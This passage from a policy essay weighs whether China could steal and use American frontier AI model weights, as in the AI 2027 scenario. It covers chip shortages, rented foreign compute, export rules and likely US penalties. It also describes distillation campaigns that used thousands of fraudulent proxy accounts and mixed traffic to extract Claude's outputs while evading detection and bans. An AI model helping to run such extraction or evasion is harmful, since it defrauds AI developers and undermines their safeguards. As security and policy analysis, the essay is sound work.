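In *AI 2027*, China's isolated zone at the Tianwan power plant holds 40% of the country's AI computing power when the theft takes place. That total equalled 3 million H100s in mid-2026. Even if it had not grown since, the zone would have the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about as many as Colossus 2 and nearly 15 times as many as Horinger. No site in China appears to be that large.

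China could still run a stolen model at many smaller sites. Training a large model requires chips that exchange data constantly, but copies of a finished model can work separately. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at the conversion rate Cottier and Bye used. But other users already have these chips, so the government would have to take them from companies that are short of chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei couldn't meet even domestic demand. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

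Cotra's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the shortage of chips would slow a thief's research. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%, or about a fifth as much. (Epoch AI's count of Chinese-owned leading chips was lower still.) With the same model and amount of labour, but a fifth of the chips for experiments, Chinese research would run at about 43% of the American speed. But most of the labour would come from copies of the model, which also need chips. If China could run only a fifth as many copies, its speed would fall to about 19%.

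This comparison treats each country as a single project, though neither is one. It also assumes that chips for experiments matter as much as labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, pointed out that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest versions of the idea that chips limit research. Davidson still thought the limit might appear later. A thief with fewer chips would presumably reach it before Anthropic.

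Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud", 2026) recounted a South China Morning Post report that put this remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than 12 times Horinger's capacity. It would be very risky for a state to run newly stolen American weights on foreign machines, because the owner or an intelligence service might recognise them. But it could move ordinary work abroad and use the chips this freed at home.

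A new American rule makes that harder. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. Chips may still reach China by other routes. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

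China's chip shortage limits what it could do with a stolen model, but it also makes training an equivalent one harder, so stolen weights would save China more work than they would save a country with plenty of chips. The Cipher Brief suggested that Chinese companies could partly get around the shortage by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power to run. But these would be weaker, and distillation itself takes computing power. On balance, a theft in 2026 or early 2027 would probably help China less than the theft of Agent-2 helps DeepCent, even if the stolen model were just as good.

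### What the distillation campaigns show

Chinese companies have found another way to copy American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. The three companies concentrated on different abilities, such as reasoning, programming and tool use. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts against Gemini.

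These campaigns didn't copy any weights. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens of output, all 16 million exchanges would total about 72 gigabytes, or 2.4% of the size of Agent-2's file. An upload limit would not stop them, because the data left as ordinary answers to customers.

On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), the memo referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to the memo, distilled models don't fully match the originals, but they let foreign actors develop comparable products for much less money.

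The memo attributed the campaigns to foreign entities "principally based in China", which is weaker than accusing the Chinese government. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the actors as "China-backed", but the published quotations from the memo don't establish that the state ordered or paid for the campaigns. Commercial rivalry would be enough to explain them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models, and as a new round of technology controls.

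Distillation continued well after it was exposed. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers noticed people with suspected links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and in January 2025 a White House official publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation. A year later, the targeted companies described a larger problem. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The memo treated the campaigns as ongoing in April. There is less public evidence about the following months, but in November The Business Times named a crackdown on distillation as a threat to Chinese AI development, which suggests that Chinese companies continued to depend on distillation.

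This persistence gives some support to the idea that a thief might accept being detected. The organisers must have known by early 2026 that American companies could detect them and would name them publicly, and they seem to have decided that the benefits outweighed the embarrassment. They hid their activity by using proxies and mixing their requests with unrelated traffic, but mainly to keep each account working for as long as possible. The thieves in *AI 2027* hide in a similar way until they have the weights.

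But distillation is far less risky than stealing weights. A company that loses half of its accounts keeps all the answers it has collected, whereas half of a weights file is generally useless. The company can also open new accounts the next day, while a state that loses its spies may need years to replace them. And the organisers broke an AI developer's terms of service, which is much less serious than ordering an intelligence service to break into its servers. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how much risk a government would accept.

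Successful distillation also gives China less reason to steal weights. If Chinese companies can stay about seven months behind at low cost, they would gain less from stolen weights, and a theft might lead to measures that cut off distillation as well. China has more reason to steal unreleased models, because its companies can't distil a model they can't query. If American companies keep their strongest models for internal use, or succeed in blocking distillation, China could get those abilities only by developing them independently, stealing the know-how, or stealing the weights.

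### What the penalty might be

American responses to foreign hacking have mostly been modest. About four months after the SolarWinds campaign was discovered, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. In July 2021 it joined its allies in blaming China's Ministry of State Security for hacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers, but imposed no sanctions for it. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company for its part in break-ins at American telecommunications firms. The Cipher Brief notes that the breach was so severe that officials told Americans to use encrypted messaging. Planners who looked only at this record would expect public blame, some indictments and sanctions on a few organisations, and perhaps nothing for months. They would also see that such measures had not stopped China, since the security company CrowdStrike counted 150% more China-linked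 activity in 2024 than the year before.

AI theft could bring harsher penalties because both governments now treat AI as central to their power. So far, the United States has mostly threatened penalties. In the April memo, the White House promised to share information with AI companies, help them build defences and look for ways to punish offenders. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the day before the memo. It would require the government to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Both steps were responses to distillation, and stealing a company's best model from its servers would presumably provoke a stronger response.

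*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes increasing the pressure in stages. The government would first restrict exports to the three companies. It would then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud providers from selling them computing power for training, and to sanction individual executives and engineers. If that failed, it would freeze the companies' assets and threaten foreign firms that did business with them. The paper's author considered the existing consequences to be close to zero.

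Chinese planners would also notice weaknesses in the proposal. Chinese companies on earlier lists set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and American prosecutors could rarely enforce an indictment against someone in China. Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States still can't replace on a large scale. The sanctions are also designed for companies that want to do business abroad, so an intelligence service that ran a stolen model in a closed government laboratory would have much less to lose, although the rest of China's AI industry might suffer.

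Recent diplomacy gives China more to lose if it is caught stealing weights. In January 2026, the Trump administration began reviewing sales of some advanced chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming refusal. A theft would be an obvious reason to reverse that change. Axios also reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. If Chinese leaders fear that American companies will lose control of their AI, they may value these talks more than another few months of progress.

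The talks could also shield a state that stole weights from the consequences. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes that the memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, and Axios thought it might complicate the visit. The two governments still agreed on a dialogue five months later. A president who wanted an agreement might play down a theft, or use it privately as a bargaining chip.

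The restrictions the United States has already imposed also weaken its threats. The rule on remote access took effect within weeks of the November meeting, although nobody had publicly accused China of stealing weights. If Chinese leaders expect to lose access to American chips anyway, the threat of losing it after a theft won't deter them much. To make the penalty credible, the United States would have to offer China something valuable and make clear that China would lose it after a theft.
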